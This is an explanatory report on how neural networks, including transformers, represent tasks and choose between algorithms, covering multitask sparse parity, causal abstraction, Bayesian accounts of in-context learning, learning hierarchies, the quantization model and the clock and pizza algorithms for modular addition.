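# How neural networks represent tasks and choose between algorithms

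## What a task, an algorithm and a task structure are

An artificial neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and the weights normally stay fixed after that. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The same model can translate a sentence, add two numbers, sort a list or name the capital of Peru. It uses the same weights for all of these tasks, so something in how it processes the input must determine which computation it performs. A second question is which method the network learns for each task, since there is usually more than one way to add numbers or sort a list.

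In this report, a task is a mapping from inputs to outputs, which researchers specify in practice with a dataset of examples. An algorithm is one step-by-step way of computing a task's outputs. Task structure is how tasks relate inside a network, especially how much computation they share.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Unlike weights, they change with every input. Each token position has a running list of activations called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

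A typical layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information between positions, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the position where the model predicts the next word. The MLP then transforms the activations at each position separately. Much of the controlled work on tasks uses a simpler network, an MLP on its own without attention.

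In in-context learning, examples in the prompt set the task without naming it, and the model's weights don't change. For example, a capable model continues "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" with "late". If the examples had paired English words with their French translations, it would have continued with the French word for "early". The weights are the same in both cases, so the information that distinguishes the two tasks must be in the activations.

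### Circuits plus a classifier

*A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, a LessWrong post by Kaarel and RP (2024), offers one simple picture of how this could work. In this picture, a network contains simple circuits for specific tasks and a classifier, or a family of classifiers, that determines which circuits run on a given input. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The post gives the example of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, which can complete "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". One mechanism finds the right name and, if the picture is correct, another detects that the sentence calls for such a name.

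Some pairs of tasks will share more computation than others. The post therefore proposes arranging tasks in a tree, with tasks that share more computation closer together, and lists several ways to measure the distance between them. In the simplest tree, which has depth 1, one classifier runs on every input and picks a single task, and then the algorithm for that task runs. The post calls this structure unlikely.

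The shape of the tree matters in practice, most clearly for unlearning. If a model uses nearly all the same computation to design vaccines and bioweapons, nobody can remove much of its ability to design bioweapons without damaging its ability to design vaccines.

A dataset used to define a task may not correspond to anything the network treats as one kind of input. A researcher's set of "addition problems" might mix sums that the model recalls with sums that it computes, and the single label would hide the difference. Kaarel and his co-author think such a mismatch is plausibly the default, so they would prefer methods that discover tasks from the network over methods that start from a researcher's guess.

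### Multitask sparse parity

This picture is easiest to examine when the experimenter has built the tasks. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input has control bits, exactly one of which is on, and task bits, which vary freely. The control bit that is on selects a subtask, and each subtask is to compute the parity of its own fixed subset of the task bits. The parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise.

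Take three control bits and four task bits, and hold the task bits at 1010.

| Control bits | Subtask they select | Correct output for task bits 1010 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | parity of bits 1 and 3 | 0 |
| 010 | parity of bits 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 001 | parity of bits 2 and 3 | 1 |

Bits 1 and 3 are both on, so their parity is 0. Bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off, so their parity is 1. For the same task bits, the control bits alone determine the correct answer. The network isn't given these rules and has to learn them from examples.

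Michaud and colleagues trained MLPs with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) on a version of the task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask required computing the parity of three of the 100 task bits. Error on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped abruptly, and it tended to drop first on the common subtasks.

As a model of task structure, this is a lookup table, or a tree of depth 1. Each control bit selects a rule, and the rules aren't designed to be related. The structure is richer when subtasks share parts. Suppose one subtask asks for the parity of bits 1, 3 and 5, and another for the parity of bits 1, 3 and 6. A network could compute each from scratch, or it could compute the parity of bits 1 and 3 once and then combine the result with bit 5 or bit 6, depending on the control bits. The second method has the structure of a small tree, with one shared step followed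 by two branches. Kaarel suggests longer versions, in which each subtask is a chain of small Boolean operations with a binary label such as 01101 or 01111. Those two subtasks would share their first three operations and branch at the fourth.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on a problem whose subtasks can share computation in this way. Four subtasks each ask for the parity of their own four bits, and a composite subtask asks for the parity of all sixteen. When MLPs with two hidden layers trained on all five subtasks, 27 of 40 runs learned the composite within two billion samples. When they trained on the composite alone, none of 40 did. The obvious explanation, which the paper also gives, is that the networks compute the four small parities first and then take the parity of the results, but this is inferred from learning speed.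 Networks can also share computation without having cleanly separated parts. In a related experiment, pruning neurons to keep one composite subtask often left a different one partly intact, to a degree that varied from run to run.

### Rival pictures

A network can solve the parity problem without classifying the input before it computes. It could compute all three parities in the table on every input and output c1·p1 + c2·p2 + c3·p3, where c1, c2 and c3 are the control bits and p1, p2 and p3 are the parities. Only one control bit is on, so the sum equals the parity for that bit's subtask. The selection happens when the network combines the results. Alternatively, a network could give the same answers by using its control bits to hold the hidden units for the other subtasks at zero, so that it never computes those parities.

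*A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* raises the possibility in a footnote that a network's algorithms are always running, but doesn't settle whether they are. It adds that the ablation studies of GPT-2 could easily have missed a task classifier.

An experimenter could tell the two networks apart by their activations, using a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Here the experimenter would switch on the control bit for bits 1 and 3 and probe for the parity of bits 1 and 4, which this input does not need. If the probe succeeds, the unneeded circuit seems to have run. However, a wide layer of random weights can already make a two-bit parity readable, so the experimenter should also check that the same probe fails on an untrained network. Even then, a successful probe does not show that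 the network uses the parity. To test that, the experimenter can ablate a component, which means removing it or replacing its output with an average, and check which subtasks get worse.

There is some indirect evidence from language models, though it is old. Michaud and colleagues measured how prediction error on individual tokens changed with model size in Pythia, a family of open models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. For some tokens, the error dropped at one particular size. More typically, it dropped at several sizes, which they interpret as several units of skill contributing to a single prediction. This interpretation assumes their hypothesis that skills come in discrete units. If it is right, it counts against a depth-1 tree with one algorithm per input, but it doesn't show whether irrelevant circuits also run.

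A reader's comment under the LessWrong post raised two further doubts. One was whether a tree is the right shape. The commenter had no counterexample, but one can be built from parities. Let p be the parity of bits 1 and 2, q that of bits 3 and 4, and r that of bits 5 and 6. Task A combines p with q, task B combines q with r, and task C combines p with r. Each pair of tasks shares exactly one intermediate result, and no result is common to all three. A tree that puts A and B on one branch because they share q has to place C further away, although C shares just as much with each of them. A graph of shared components can represent all three overlaps equally. Whether networks trained on text contain many such cases is an empirical question.

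The other doubt was whether identifying a subtask is clearly separate from computing it, or whether it is "all just tasks all the way down". In the parity problem, the control bits label the subtask, so the two steps are easy to separate in theory. A language model has to infer from the prompt that the examples are translations, which may require processing their meaning, and that is part of translating. Even in the parity network, a hidden unit that receives a control bit and two task bits is identifying the subtask and computing it at the same time.

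### What it takes to implement an algorithm

All of these pictures assume that a network can contain one algorithm and not another that gives the same outputs. The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis help explain this assumption, and *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends them to researchers on neural networks. At the computational level, a cash register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits and carry, or it might work in binary. At the implementation level, it might be made of gears or silicon. A task belongs to the computational level and an algorithm to the algorithmic level, and someone who sees only correct sums can't tell which algorithm produced them.

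Morrison's *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (2024) gives a simple example of two algorithms that compute the same function. Doubling a number and then adding two, 2x + 2, always gives the same result as adding one and then doubling, 2(x + 1), so a definition based only on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. The standard alternative requires the network to have parts that match the algorithm's steps, so a network implements 2(x + 1) only if some intermediate part corresponds to x + 1. Morrison objects that researchers have found such parts in only a handful of cases, and proposes using learning speed instead. A network that implements 2x + 2 should learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, because the first takes one adjustment and the second takes two. The reverse holds for a network that implements 2(x + 1), which needs only one adjustment to reach 4x + 4.

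Most of the field has kept the idea of matching parts and made it causal. The main tool is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention: run the network on one input, but overwrite an activation with the value it takes on another input, and see what comes out. Return to the parity of three bits, which one can compute by combining the first two and then adding the third, or by combining the last two and then adding the first. Suppose a certain activation carries the intermediate result. Run the network on 101, where the correct answer is 0, and patch in that activation from a run on 001. If it carries the parity of the first two bits, its value changes from 1 to 0 and the output should flip to 1. If it carries the parity of the last two, its value is 1 in both runs and the output should stay at 0. So two algorithms that agree on every ordinary input make different predictions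 under patching. (The trick fails on Morrison's example: a swap of 2x and a swap of x + 1 both simply produce the other input's answer.)

The general theory is called causal abstraction. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives the usual set-up, in which an algorithm is a graph with input nodes, output nodes and inner nodes for the intermediate values. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the network as a causal graph too. The algorithm abstracts the network if swapping an inner value in the algorithm has the same effect as swapping the matching activation in the network, for every pair of inputs in a dataset. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a philosophical account of implementation on this relation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). Large models rarely satisfy it exactly, so researchers usually report the proportion of swaps that have the same effect in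 both, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes. Inspecting the weights can't replace this test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets the weights of one small network by hand so that it implements a known algorithm, then trains another on the same task, and looking at the trained weights doesn't reveal whether the second network implements the algorithm.

To test whether a network matches an algorithm, somebody has to specify which activations correspond to which inner node, and a sufficiently complicated correspondence can perform the algorithm's computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that with no limit on the correspondence, any network matches any algorithm, and that even networks with random weights can score well. A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore needs both successful interventions and a simple correspondence,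 but researchers do not yet agree on how simple it must be.

### Two senses of selection

"The network selects an algorithm" can mean two things. In selection by training, training determines which algorithm the weights implement. In selection at run time, the input determines which of a trained network's existing computations runs. Switching the control bits from 100 to 010 is an example of selection at run time, and it takes one pass through fixed weights.

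Morrison's experiment shows the other sense. He trained two copies of a small network on outputs of 2x + 2, with different random starting weights. One copy then learned 4x + 4 and similar mappings faster, while the other was faster on 4x + 2 and mappings similar to that. If learning speed is a fair guide, the two networks had learned different algorithms from the same training data. Morrison compared only one pair of networks, but the general point does not depend on that pair. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) treats the possibility that networks perform equally well in training but compute differently internally as a central problem for AI safety, because such networks can behave differently on new inputs.

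A network's task structure depends on its training data as well as its starting weights. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained networks on parity problems in which a "child" task builds on the output of a "parent" task, and varied only how often each appeared. When child examples were 1.1 times as frequent as parent examples, the networks learned the parents first, which fits a deep structure that reuses the parent's result. When child examples were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of the children first, which fits a flat structure of direct shortcuts. Because the target functions were the same throughout, the result suggests that a network's task structure can't be inferred from the tasks alone. The researchers infer the two structures from the order of learning and the shape of the error curves over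 three runs, and they have not tested their framework on large language models.

The two kinds of selection can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose that bits 3 and 7 agree in every training example. The parity of bits 1 and 3 then fits the data as well as the parity of bits 1 and 7. A network that has learned the wrong rule will fail whenever bits 3 and 7 differ, whatever its control bits. Another network may have learned the right rule but give the same wrong answer because something in an unfamiliar input triggered the circuit for a different subtask. More varied training data would help the first network. The second already contains the right computation, so an experimenter could in principle get the right answer by patching the activations that select the subtask, without changing any weights.

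## What theory predicts about how tasks are organised in a network

### Selection as Bayesian inference

In the parity problem, the control bits leave no doubt about the task. A prompt made of examples usually does leave some doubt, because several tasks could have produced the same examples. An ideal predictor would weigh those tasks by how well each one fits. Write C for the context (the examples so far), x for the new input, y for its output and z for a task. The rules of probability give

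p(y | x, C) = Σ_z p(z | x, C) · p(y | x, z, C),

where the sum runs over all tasks. Two assumptions simplify this. If the new input adds no further clue about the task, the first factor is just p(z | C). If the examples matter only because they help to identify the task, the second factor is p(y | x, z). Then

p(y | x, C) = Σ_z p(z | C) · p(y | x, z).

The prediction is an average of the predictions for each task z, weighted by p(z | C), the probability of that task given the context C. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the task's prior probability times the probability of the examples in C under that task. Using p(z | C) assumes that the new input x gives no further information about the task, which is often false for language. If x is in French, for example, that is a clue to the task, and the weight has to be p(z | C, x) instead.

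Dice make a simple example because they have no x. Suppose the training data consist of series of rolls, and each series comes from one of two equally common dice. Die A is fair. Die B lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. A six is therefore three times as probable with B as with A, and any other face is 0.6 times as probable. After the rolls 6, 6, 2, the odds are 3 × 3 × 0.6 = 5.4 to 1 in favour of B, a probability of 0.844. The predicted probability that the next roll is a six is then 0.844 × 1/2 + 0.156 × 1/6 = 0.448.

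Suppose a new die, unlike A or B, comes up 2 ten times in a row. A predictor that averages over only A and B puts nearly all its weight on A, because A gives 2s more often than B. It forecasts another 2 with probability 0.166, and no run of 2s can raise that above 1/6. A different predictor counts how often each face has come up, adds one to every count so that no face gets a probability of zero, and forecasts another 2 with probability (10 + 1)/(10 + 6) = 0.688.

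Averaging over A and B is task retrieval, as the context only identifies a task from training. Counting is task learning because it estimates the new die's probabilities from its rolls. But counting does worse on familiar dice. After 6, 6, 2 it gives a six a probability of only 0.333, when the die is probably B and the true chance is probably a half. Both predictors are Bayesian, since counting with one added per face is what the formula gives when z ranges over every possible die and all are equally probable beforehand. A network that does Bayesian inference may therefore be retrieving tasks or learning them, depending on the range of tasks it averages over.

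Xie, Liang and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). A document tends to stay on one subject, so a model that predicts text well has to infer the hidden concept behind the document from its opening. Given a prompt of examples, the model infers the concept they share in the same way. Xie and colleagues built a small synthetic dataset with this structure, and both transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network for sequences) showed in-context learning on it. Their networks were also sensitive to the order of the examples, as large language models are. The simple formula can't produce this sensitivity when the examples are independent, because multiplying the same probabilities in a different order gives the same posterior.

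A hidden task should take few examples to identify, even among many candidates. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports an upper bound on in-context error proportional to log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components (here, tasks) in the mixture and τ is the context length. Going from a thousand tasks to a million would only double the context length needed for the same bound.

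We can test whether a forecaster is Bayesian without knowing which tasks it averages over. If the order of the rolls carries no information, a Bayesian forecast must stay the same on average after each new roll, which is called the martingale property. After 6, 6, 2 the forecast for a six is 0.448. If a six comes next, the forecast rises to 0.481, and otherwise it falls to 0.421. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new forecasts average 0.448. *AutoElicit* (2024) mentions evidence from the same year that language models violate this property, and work by Dalal and Misra suggesting that in-context learning is consistent with Bayesian learning. A violation rules out exact Bayesian inference on data of this kind, but a model could still be roughly Bayesian, or could treat the order of a list as meaningful, as it usually is in text. Both findings concern models from 2024 or earlier.

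Even a perfect match between outputs would not show how the network computes them. A network could forecast the dice by counting sixes and other faces and converting the two counts directly into a prediction, without any activation that represents the probability of B. In the parity problem, the weighted sum of all three parities is the Bayesian formula with all the weight on one task, but other methods also give the right answers.

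### Why a hierarchy might form

The formula treats tasks as a list of unrelated items. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives one reason to expect them to form a tree. It studies deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights. Two such layers, W1 and W2, compute the same function as the single matrix W2·W1, but they learn differently from a single layer.

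One of their datasets has four living things and seven features, which one could label as follows.

| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to the features that vary with it, and has a strength s, its singular value. The pattern common to all four items has a strength of √7, or about 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.73. The contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1. The animal-plant contrast is stronger than these two because it involves all four items, while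 they involve only two each.

For each pattern, the network's current strength a is the product of a first-layer weight c and a second-layer weight d. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes c at a rate proportional to d(s − a), and d at a rate proportional to c(s − a). If both start small and equal, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where the constant τ sets the time scale. The factor s − a is the remaining error. The factor a makes learning slow at first, because a pattern that the network hardly represents gets only tiny updates. Growth then speeds up and levels off near s. From a small starting strength ε, the network gets to within ε of s in a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so stronger patterns come earlier. With a single layer the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, the time is about τ ln(s/ε), and the strength of a pattern hardly matters.

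With τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.0001, the two-layer network reaches half strength on the common pattern at time 1.9, on animals and plants at 2.8, and on the two finest contrasts at 4.6. A single layer starting from zero reaches half strength on all of them at 0.7. For a while, the two-layer network separates animals from plants but gives nearly the same answers for the canary and the salmon. Its output for whether the salmon flies rises towards 0.5, since one of the two animals flies, and falls back to 0 once the network has learned the canary–salmon contrast. Saxe and colleagues compare this rise and fall to false beliefs children sometimes hold, for example that worms have bones.

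Saxe and colleagues also proved a more general result. Suppose each feature starts with some value at the root of a tree and passes down the branches, with a small chance of flipping at every step. In data generated this way, broader distinctions always have larger singular values, so a deep linear network learns them first. The network learns a tree because the data has that structure. When the items form a ring, it learns wave-like patterns around the ring instead. Some features, such as sex, cut across the tree of species. They also constructed other hierarchies in which the finer categories have larger singular values, so the network learns them earlier.

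Saxe and colleagues' solution assumes small starting weights, slow learning and nearly uncorrelated inputs. It is also about items and features, so it applies to tasks only by analogy, with tasks in place of items and tasks with similar outputs on the same branch. The analogy is weakest for selection at run time, because switching tasks based on a prompt is context-dependent computation, which Saxe and colleagues list among the things a linear network cannot capture. Their result is good evidence that broad distinctions can come first in training, but much weaker evidence that a network first classifies its input and then runs a matching algorithm.

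### Skills learned in order of use

The quantization model instead explains the order in which a network learns by how often each skill is useful. Michaud and colleagues assume that prediction depends on many discrete skills, or quanta, such as recalling a fact or running an algorithm. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it acquires the most useful skills first. They also assume that skill frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th most common skill being useful in a share of cases proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive α.

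These assumptions could explain why average error falls smoothly as networks grow even though particular abilities appear abruptly. Suppose each case needs one skill, and lacking that skill always adds the same amount of error. Once a network has learned n skills, its avoidable error is proportional to the combined frequency of the remaining skills, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, so error falls with size at the same exponent α. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 across six of seven Pythia models, which means that doubling the parameters removes about 6% of the error, but the largest model didn't fit the curve. Error should fall more slowly with the amount of data, at an exponent of α/(α+1), because only a large dataset contains enough examples of a rare skill.

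Michaud and colleagues then tried to find the skills inside a language model. For each prediction, they computed the gradient, which describes how a small change to each weight would affect the error. If two predictions depend on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with confidence, compared their gradients in pairs, and sorted the tokens into clusters. When they used 400 clusters, many were coherent. In one cluster, the model was continuing numerical sequences, and the answer was a different number each time. More often, the predictions in a cluster were all the same token, usually predicted for the same reason.

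If the size of a cluster reflects how often the network uses a skill, the measured exponent implies that cluster sizes should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic scales. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty that Michaud and colleagues put at 0.2 or more, so it is compatible with the predicted slope but also with many others. The method also assigns every prediction to one skill, although under the theory's assumptions the error curves of most tokens suggest that they depend on several. The clusters are better evidence that gradients can group related predictions than that skills are discrete, which Michaud and colleagues call probably their riskiest assumption.

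*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates how fast error falls with training steps. Michaud and colleagues assume that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, which makes rare skills very slow to learn. Adaptive optimizers, which rescale the size of each update, can speed up the learning of rare skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time to learn the n-th skill is proportional to n under such an optimizer. Error then falls equally fast with training steps and with size. For α = 0.4, the exponent for training steps would be 0.4, compared with 0.29 in the quantization model. The paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

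Frequency can't fully explain the order in which networks learn tasks, since the networks of Minniti and colleagues could learn a parent task before a slightly more common child task that builds on it. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a graph of dependencies might describe skills better than a list. Their model also doesn't explain how an input triggers the skill it needs.

### Testing the context or comparing results

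*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that such a mechanism is possible in transformers by constructing weights that implement it. The prompts in their theory are lists of inputs with numerical labels, followed by one input without a label. Their basic component does gradient descent on temporary coefficients held in the activations, while the transformer's weights stay fixed. One attention layer compares the coefficients' predictions with the labels in the prompt and moves the coefficients one step towards a better fit. A transformer with L + 1 layers can approximate L such steps. Bai and colleagues used variations on this component to build several standard statistical methods.

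In one of their constructions, the transformer tests the prompt and then picks an algorithm. Some prompts call for classification, with labels of 0 or 1, and others for regression, with labels that can be any number. A single attention layer with six heads scores each label as 1 if it is exactly 0 or 1, and as 0 if it is clearly neither, then averages the scores. Labels of 0, 1, 1, 0 get an average score of 1, while labels of 0.3, 1.7 and −2.1 get 0. When all the labels are binary, the transformer outputs approximately what logistic regression (a standard method for classification) would predict. When the labels are spread out, it almost always outputs approximately what least squares would. This is close to the picture of circuits plus a classifier, except that the classifier here only checks the format of the labels.

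Another construction runs several algorithms and selects between them by validation. It splits the examples into a training part and a validation part, fits every algorithm on the training part, and uses whichever does best on the validation part, or an average of the best few. For example, a prompt might contain the input-label pairs (1, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 2.4), with the last held back for validation. Least squares fits a slope of 2 to the first two pairs. Ridge regression, which penalises large slopes, fits a slope of 1 if the penalty is 2. On the held-back input they predict 4 and 2. The label is 2.4, so the transformer uses ridge regression, and for a new input of 3 it predicts 3 rather than 6. The network runs all the candidate algorithms on every prompt and selects between them when it combines their results, like the parity network that computes all three parities.

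Bai and colleagues applied the second method to prompts with different amounts of noise in their labels. Noisier labels need a stronger penalty. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in some prompts and 0.1 in others, the best penalty is 25 times as large for the noisier prompts. The ideal Bayesian prediction is a weighted average of ridge regressions, one for each noise level, with weights that depend on the examples in a complicated way. The transformer that picks by validation doesn't compute those weights, but its extra error over the Bayesian ideal shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. A network's predictions can therefore be very close to the Bayesian ideal even when it uses a simpler method to compute them.

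They also trained a transformer on a mixture of these two noise levels. It came close to the best possible error on both, and with 20 examples in the prompt it beat ridge regression with any single fixed penalty. Transformers trained on one noise level did nearly as well as possible on that level and worse on the other. So a trained transformer can adapt its method to the prompt without being told which one to use. These error curves do not show which mechanism it learned, since a network that tests the noise level first could produce them too.

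An existence proof has a similar gap. The constructions use a simplified form of attention, and Bai and colleagues chose the weights instead of training them. The paper bounds how many training sequences are enough to learn such a transformer, but doesn't establish that gradient descent will reach the constructed weights. The composite parity task of Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark shows why this matters. Their networks could represent the sixteen-bit parity, but never learned it when trained on it alone.

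### The same function with different representations

Theory also limits what one can infer from a trained network's activations. In the solution that Saxe and colleagues derive, the canary's hidden-layer activations are 1.41 units from the salmon's and 1.65 from the oak's, so the distances reflect the tree. Multiplying the first-layer weights for the canary–salmon contrast by ten and dividing the matching second-layer weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. But the canary is then 14.1 units from the salmon and 7.2 from the oak, so a tree reconstructed from these distances would group the canary with the oak.

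Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, characterised all the optimal solutions of two-layer linear networks and found almost no limit on how the hidden layer can represent the inputs. In a task about a hierarchy of items, they chose weights that arranged the items in the shape of an elephant in the hidden layer, with no loss of accuracy. In a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits, they reshaped the activations on 1,024 training images to resemble a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any image in the training set.

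If representations reflect the task, some pressure must make them do so. Braun and colleagues show that in linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights is enough, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs are not. With suitably scaled noise in the weights, the expected error grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared second-layer weights. In the canary example, that sum is 12.8 for the original network and 110.8 for the stretched one, so small random changes to the weights increase the error far more after the stretching. All solutions that minimise this sum share the same pattern of similarities between items, which the training data determine.

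One common method predicts one network's activations from another's by linear regression and treats success as a sign that the two process information similarly. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, success depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. Another common method trains a linear probe on hidden activations. When the weights drifted among equally good solutions, a probe trained at the start soon failed, although the network's outputs on the training data were unchanged. A probe can therefore fail because the representation has changed, even though the network's computation still works.

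How serious this is for trained networks depends on which solutions training finds, and Braun and colleagues assume no particular training method in their analysis. The solution found depends partly on the starting weights. Saxe and colleagues trained two linear networks from small random weights, and both developed nearly identical patterns of similarity between items. Two networks that started from large random weights developed different patterns, although both had learned the same function.

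## Small networks that can solve one task in several ways

Morrison's pair of networks suggested that training can produce different algorithms for the same task. To test this, researchers train small networks on a task they understand completely and then work out how each network solves it. Most of these networks learn only one task, so the differences between them come from training rather than from the prompt.

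### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 12, it works like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on this task and found that it represents numbers as points on circles and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this algorithm the clock and described an alternative, the pizza. They used a modulus of 59, but the steps are easier to follow with 12.

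On a circle of 12 numbers, neighbours are 30° apart. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The clock algorithm multiplies these coordinates according to the formulas for adding angles:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

The result is (0.866, 0.5), the point at 30°, which is where the number 1 is. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(30° × (a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs. The correct answer always scores 1 and its two neighbours always score 0.866. (The algorithm also goes by the name Fourier multiplication, for instance in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).)

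The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), which is at an angle of 15°, half of the required 30°. The midpoint between 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, is at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is equivalent to 30°. All pairs that add up to 1 therefore have midpoints on a single line through the centre, and the network only has to determine which line a midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t. The MLP in these networks can easily compute absolute values, whereas attention is better suited to multiplying two inputs.

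The pizza method's scores shrink as the midpoint gets closer to the centre. The correct answer beats its neighbours by 0.129 for 0 + 1, but by only 0.035 for 10 + 3. The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other, because all such pairs have their midpoint at the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers spaced differently on each, so that a pair far apart on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got all of them right.

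Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. The first checks whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs, as it does in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm. The second, gradient symmetricity, compares how the output responds to small changes in each input's representation. The two responses are the same in the pizza algorithm because averaging treats both inputs alike, whereas they generally differ in the clock algorithm because the effect of changing one factor in a multiplication depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99% in their example of a pizza network and 33% in their example of a clock network.

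Architecture seemed to determine which algorithm a network learned. The pizza network had constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight every time, and the clock network had ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed the two kinds of attention, and these switched sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share, which they attribute to extra width helping the other layers more than attention. But neither algorithm was the usual outcome, as only 34% of their one-layer transformers and about a tenth of the deeper ones met their strict criterion for arranging numbers in circles. They left most of the other solutions unexplained.

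### Whether they are different algorithms

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock algorithm doesn't occur in practice. They trained hundreds of networks with constant and with ordinary attention, and examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to the MLP's neurons would form a circle if attention had already added the angles, but in both kinds of network they mostly formed a filled disc of midpoints, as the pizza algorithm predicts. In the two published networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation among neurons tuned to the same circle.

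Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained an MLP that receives the two numbers side by side. It kept the two angles separate, and its activations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of this torus. They therefore propose that all these networks compute the angle of the sum from the angles of the inputs, although their intermediate activations form different shapes.

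They give strong evidence that attention doesn't finish the clock's multiplication, since it can't have done so if the MLP receives little more than the midpoint. But the two kinds of attention led to somewhat different networks. In their tests, gradient symmetricity differed greatly between the two groups, although it couldn't classify every network correctly. They also found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention partly respond to the sum of the angles before the MLP has done anything, which they interpret as attention doing a little of the nonlinear computation. So the architectures may differ in how much attention contributes. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on whether the definition of the algorithm includes the intermediate steps.

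In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that measures the degree to which two networks use the same algorithm, without requiring a description of either algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If they aren't, the two networks count as equivalent. To calibrate the test, they hand-coded six ways of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that use sorting and two that use counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting methods had an average equivalence of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting methods. The test relies on linear similarity between activations, which Braun and colleagues showed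 can be misleading, and averaging over many variants may not fully solve that problem.

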